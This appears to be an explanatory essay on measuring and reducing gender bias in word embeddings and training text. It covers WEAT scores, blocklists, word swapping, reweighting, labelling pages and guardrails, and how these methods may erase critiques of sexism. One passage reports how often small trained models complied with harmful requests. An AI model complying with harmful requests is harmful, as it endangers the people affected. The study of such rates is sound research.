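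Some of the programs detected hate speech. Others identified which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". A biased program might wrongly match "she" with the nurse. Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores had a moderately high correlation with the programs' bias in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

Because of Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to lower the WEAT score without changing what a program does, so they avoided it. But Zhao and colleagues had already found a clear change in a pronoun program, which they tested on sentences that match occupational stereotypes and on the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. The table shows the program's accuracy as F1 scores, which combine the share of correct links between words that it finds with the share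 of its links that are correct.

| Vectors | Match stereotype | Contradict stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after Bolukbasi's method | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Bolukbasi's method nearly halved the gap, while the program's score on ordinary text fell only from 66.5 to 66.2. The average gender component of the occupation words fell from 0.080 to 0.019, compared with 0.052 for GN-GloVe. In this small comparison, vectors with a smaller gender component also showed less bias in use.

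The kind of task may explain the difference. To resolve a pronoun, a program has to connect "she" with "nurse" or "farmer", and the method removes that direct link. In Gonen and Goldberg's hiring example, the application contains no pronouns, so the program would rely on links between neutral words, which the method leaves almost intact. The pronoun result is therefore more encouraging for search engines that compare names with job titles than for programs that learn from whole CVs.

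Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the correlations were also weak because the word lists for the vectors and the tests of the programs often measured different biases. A score for associating men with careers, for example, may have little to do with how a program handles abuse aimed at women. Katô and Miyao instead measured the vectors with characteristic words from the data used to test each program. The correlations were then moderate to high for some tests, but still weak or absent for others.

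This matters for critiques because the usual word lists cover careers, family, science and the arts. A good score on those lists doesn't show that gender associations with "hysteria" or "assault" are gone, and none of these studies checked whether associations with such words lead to unfair decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished program. They also labelled 10,000 tweets as aimed at men, women or neither, so developers can compare how often a hate speech filter makes mistakes on each group of tweets. Someone would also have to label which tweets are critiques of sexism to find out whether the filter wrongly removes them.

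## What happens when the training text is changed instead

A method that works on finished vectors can't treat a critique differently from an endorsement, because the vectors contain no sentences. Someone who still has the training text could treat them differently. But most methods that change the text, or the counts a program takes from it, don't account for what the writer was arguing, and some delete critiques.

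### Deleting documents

The simplest remedy is to delete the documents that most increase a bias score and retrain the model. Influence estimates can identify these documents, and deleting 0.07% of the New York Times articles was enough to reverse the association of men with science.

This method chooses articles by their effect on the score, so it would keep some critiques and delete others. It would keep the article about the glass ceiling in astronomy, which lowered the score. But if the test measured how close words for women and men are to "hysteria", the method would probably delete columns that call female hysteria a myth. It might delete them before the sexist articles, because a column about the myth may repeat "women" and "hysteria" a dozen times, while a casual sexist remark pairs them once.

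Losing passages that reject the stereotype may be acceptable for a word embedding, since the developer wants to weaken the association anyway. The loss matters more if somebody later trains a contextual model on the same text, because that model would have fewer such passages to learn from.

### What a blocklist removed from C4

A blocklist is cruder because it deletes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the document is about. The best-documented case is C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models such as T5. Its blocklist was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

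In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion words to 156 billion (about 21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the remaining ones. Longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word, so long newspaper articles are at particular risk of removal.

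Much of the text the blocklist deleted was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law or politics. Some of the deleted pages discussed same-sex marriage. The blocklist also deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets identified the dialects, so these percentages are approximate, but the gap is large.

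The blocklist contains the word "sex", so it would remove an article condemning sex discrimination. It would probably keep "Women are prone to hysteria", which contains no obscene word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build collections of training text.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter training text, but it has become harder to find out how. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and eight other models didn't mention filtering for harmful content.

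They also ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The table shows the results of five filters for Western people. The gaps between men and women from post-colonial countries were mostly in the same direction.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
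| Profanity classifier used for the Pile corpus | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages that Reddit users recommended | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The three filters for harmful content removed text about women more often than text about men. Pornography explains part of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed text was pornographic actor. The other two filters, which select high-quality text, removed text about men more often, but they kept most of the sentences that the first three flagged as harmful.

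*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for four filters. C4's blocklist flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. But the sample for this comparison contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages don't show how often filters remove ordinary sentences about women. The table above is a better guide to that.

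Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students might have agreed with the filters more often on a random sample. One sentence they would have kept describes a Black woman singing about sex in the early years of 1970s feminism.

Neither study counted critiques separately. But much feminist writing is about sex, rape or pornography, and a filter that reacts to such words will probably delete some of it.

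### Swapping gender words

Another approach keeps every document but balances the gender words. In 2018, Lu and colleagues proposed copying the whole corpus, swapping the words in 124 pairs such as "man" and "woman" in the copy, and training on both versions. If the original contains "The woman cleaned the kitchen", the copy contains "The man cleaned the kitchen".

A refined version of the method does not swap gender words that refer to a named person, so that "Elizabeth … she … queen" doesn't become "Elizabeth … he … king". But then a sentence about Tom, "a successful and powerful executive", goes into the corpus twice unchanged, which can strengthen the stereotype.

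Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, solved this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from American records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. They also swapped the gender words in each document with a probability of one half instead of copying the corpus, since exact duplicates give it unnatural word frequencies.

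When word2vec was trained on a large collection of news text, swapping gendered words and names in the training text reduced the WEAT effect size for mathematics and the arts from 1.32 to −0.19, and the one for science and the arts from 1.50 to 0.48. The effect size for careers and family fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. The improvements were smaller when the model was trained on Wikipedia.

Swapping also partly broke up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found in debiased vectors. A measure of how well the most gendered words separated into two groups fell by 58% on the news text and 39% on Wikipedia. But on Wikipedia, a classifier could still identify a word's original gender leaning 88.9% of the time, so much of the information remained.

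Swapping also preserved legitimate gender differences better than removing the gender direction did. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news text, the error rate was 9.3% for the original vectors, slightly lower with swapping, and 27.1% for the best vectors with the gender direction removed.

### "Violence against women" after swapping

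Swapping turns "violence against women" into "violence against men". The table shows how adding a swapped copy affects the earlier example of newspaper articles condemning assaults on women.

| | Original | With swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of "women" and "assault" | 40 | 45 |
| Pairs of "men" and "assault" | 5 | 45 |
| All pairs with "women" | 1,035 | 2,035 |
| All pairs with "men" | 1,000 | 2,035 |
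| All pairs with "assault" | 535 | 1,070 |
| All pairs | 100,035 | 200,070 |
| PMI of "women" and "assault" | 2.85 | 2.05 |
| PMI of "men" and "assault" | −0.10 | 2.05 |

"Men" now co-occurs with "assault" about four times as often as expected by chance, although nobody has reported more assaults on men. Swapping the gendered words in a random half of the documents would give the same PMIs on average. The changed text treats men and women equally, but it is inaccurate because women suffer more sexual violence than men. Swapping also reverses who attacked whom, so "A man attacked a woman" becomes "A woman attacked a man".

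Swapping gendered words damages some sentences more than others. The swapped sentence "The idea that men are prone to hysteria is a myth" is odd but not false, and it removes the gap between women and men in their association with hysteria without anyone having to identify the critiques. But "Women earn less than men for the same work" becomes "Men earn less than women for the same work", which denies the injustice the writer was protesting. A word embedding can't represent the difference between those two sentences about earnings, but a contextual model could learn the false claim.

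Swapping gendered words can also cause problems where biology is involved. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 literature review, warns that blind swapping can produce "he gave birth". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that words such as "uterus" have no counterpart to swap with. They also object to the pair "murderer" and "murderess" in Lu and colleagues' list, because it treats "murderer" as a word for men.

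A developer could exempt sentences about violence, pay or childbirth from swapping. But somebody would then have to decide which gender differences are facts and which are stereotypes, and swapping is attractive partly because it avoids that decision.

### Giving some documents less weight

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and adjust how much each document counts. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, compares this to source criticism, in which scholars judge how reliable a source is before using it.

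The method starts with an estimate of how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. It then multiplies the document's co-occurrence counts by

1 − β

where β is the estimated contribution. A document that raises the score by 0.05 keeps 95% of its counts, and one that lowers it by 0.05 gets 105%. The program uses the new counts to adjust the vectors of the test words, without training the whole embedding again.

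McGovern tested this on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The effect size for gender, science and the arts fell about 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461. In a test comparing weapons with musical instruments, it fell from 1.04 to 0.964. The score on a standard analogy test stayed at about 35%. These are averages over ten runs, but McGovern didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

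The comparison with source criticism is a little misleading, because β measures a document's effect on the score, not its reliability. The method could reduce the weight of a careful history of the hysteria diagnosis but leave a sexist article at full weight because it never mentions a test word. Still, reducing a document's weight by a few percent is much milder than deleting it. The method also has to be run separately for each set of test words, so adjusting the weights for the science test does not correct the associations of "hysteria".

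### Correcting links between neutral words

In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) change the counts differently. They wanted to weaken links such as the one between "handsome" and "engineer", which can arise just because people use both words mostly about men.

Suppose an engineer is a man twice as often as a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If the rate for women is r, the average rate is

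(2/3) × 3r + (1/3) × r = 7r/3.

If engineers were men and women equally often, it would be

(1/2) × 3r + (1/2) × r = 2r.

The method would therefore reduce the co-occurrence of "handsome" and "engineer" to 2 / (7/3) = 6/7 of its original value. In practice, the program uses the words around each pair to classify the context as masculine, feminine or neither. It then uses the shares of these contexts in the whole corpus instead of assuming equal numbers.

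The table compares this with swapping, using GloVe vectors trained on web text. It shows the median WEAT effect sizes from ten training runs. The last three tests use stereotyped adjectives, such as "handsome" and "sentimental", instead of explicit gender words or names.

| Test | Ordinary GloVe | Swapping | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, gender words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
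| Science and arts, gender words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Career and home, names | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Professions, adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts, adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Swapping overcorrected the first two associations, reversing them. Correcting the counts worked better for those two and reduced the indirect stereotypes somewhat more than swapping did. But the results varied a lot between runs, and most of the indirect stereotypes remained.

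George and colleagues didn't test the method on critiques, but its formula shows how it could affect them. Suppose 80% of the contexts of "hysteria" are feminine and 20% are masculine, and "myth" appears in 30% of the feminine ones, because of the critiques, and in 5% of the masculine ones. "Myth" then appears in 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% of all contexts of "hysteria". If 30% of the contexts in the whole corpus are feminine, the corrected rate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. The method would weaken the link between "women" and "hysteria", as intended, but also halve the link between "hysteria" and "myth", one of the few traces of the critics' opinion.

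### Leavy and colleagues' proposals

One of Leavy and colleagues' two suggestions concerns how to measure bias before changing anything. In the 19th-century novels, "female" appeared 2.5 times as often as "male", which fits the idea that writers treated men as the norm and specified only women's gender. By the same measure, bias increased in The Guardian, where "female" rose from 56% of the uses of the two words in 2009 to 60% in 2018.

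They doubted this, because the media also discussed gender more in 2018. An article about the shortage of female directors has to use the phrase "female directors", perhaps many times. A raw count of gendered phrases would therefore make a newspaper look more biased the more it wrote about inequality.

One proposed measure counts the occupations that writers mark as male and female equally often, so that neither gender is the default, as The Guardian did with "writer" and "journalist". A critique that compares "male doctors" with "female doctors" adds one to each count, so it doesn't make the newspaper look worse. A critique that mentions only "female directors" still makes it look worse, so the measure only reduces the problem. It also covers only words that writers combine with "male" or "female", and it doesn't distinguish articles about a stereotype from articles that repeat it.

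Leavy and colleagues also suggest varying the order of pairs such as "husband and wife" in the training text, which may stop a model from learning that order. They see putting men first as a sign of power. Men came first in 87% of such pairs in the novels, 78% in The Guardian in 2009 and 74% in 2018. Husbands came before wives in 84% of cases in 2009 and 87% in 2018.

Reversing the order of a pair would not harm critiques, since "wives and husbands" means the same as "husbands and wives". But it would probably have little effect on an embedding, because it only moves each word two places closer to the text on one side and two places further from the text on the other. The order may have more effect on a GPT model, which learns to predict the next word. Leavy and colleagues did not test either suggestion by changing text and retraining a model.

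### Keeping the text and labelling it

If a program can't recognise critiques, one answer is to label them. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classify web pages as safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages, such as news reports and criticism of violent ideologies, discuss something harmful without promoting it.

FineWeb is a large collection of web pages for training language models. The researchers labeled 3.5% of its pages as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic. A filter that deleted every page on these subjects would remove about twelve topical pages for each toxic one.

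GPT-4o's labels are less reliable for hate and violence than for most other subjects. Humans agreed with 73% of its toxic labels in this category, and it found 61% of the pages that humans judged toxic. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident. They had not yet trained a model on the filtered text, so the labels' effect on a model was still untested.

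In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters each and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems. Models trained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. With only the safest pages, the rate rose to 43.8%, which the researchers attribute to the model never having seen harmful text and so not having learned how to respond to it. The rate fell to 33.6% when they added harmful pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and to 20.0% when they also added examples of refusals and moral education.

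The rewritten pages resemble critiques. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The results suggest that such text can improve a contextual model's behaviour. But in a word embedding, rewriting sexist pages as critiques would leave "women" and "hysteria" just as close together, and perhaps closer.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text. In a word embedding, such a marker would be another neighbour shared by "women" and "hysteria", so it could strengthen their association. To avoid this, a label would have to replace the word itself, as in the earlier idea of a separate vector for "hysteria" in critiques. Another option, also only a proposal, is to train one embedding on the critiques and another on everything else.

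Labels for a document's source are easier to produce because web pages already have addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper, tested a model trained with such labels. The model's output was less toxic when its prompt began with Wikipedia's address. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without the labels, but by less. A source is only a rough guide to stance, however. The Guardian, for example, publishes critiques, crime reports and interviews with people who hold the prejudices its columnists attack.

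Neither of these training experiments measured gender associations. The *Negation Neglect* experiments are also a reason for caution, because their models learned to treat claims as true even though the training text had labelled them as false.

### Acting only when a system makes a decision

A developer can also keep all the text and intervene only when a model produces an answer. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it, and used this information later in development.

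Maini and colleagues use their marker to choose among several possible continuations while the model writes. Their program estimates how likely the marker is to come next after each continuation, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and chooses from the rest. With this search and all the changes to the training text, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell to 8.4%.

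Many systems instead use a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests and answers. Stranisci and colleagues tested three, each with about eight billion parameters, on the same sentences as the filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, all three guardrails flagged those about women more often than those about men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails flagged only about 1.5% to 4% overall.

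Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with C4's blocklist, although they take the whole sentence as input. They may therefore block some critiques because of the words on that list. But a guardrail's mistake is easier to correct than a deletion before training, because the developer can change the rule or replace the guardrail, and the model has still learned from the critique.
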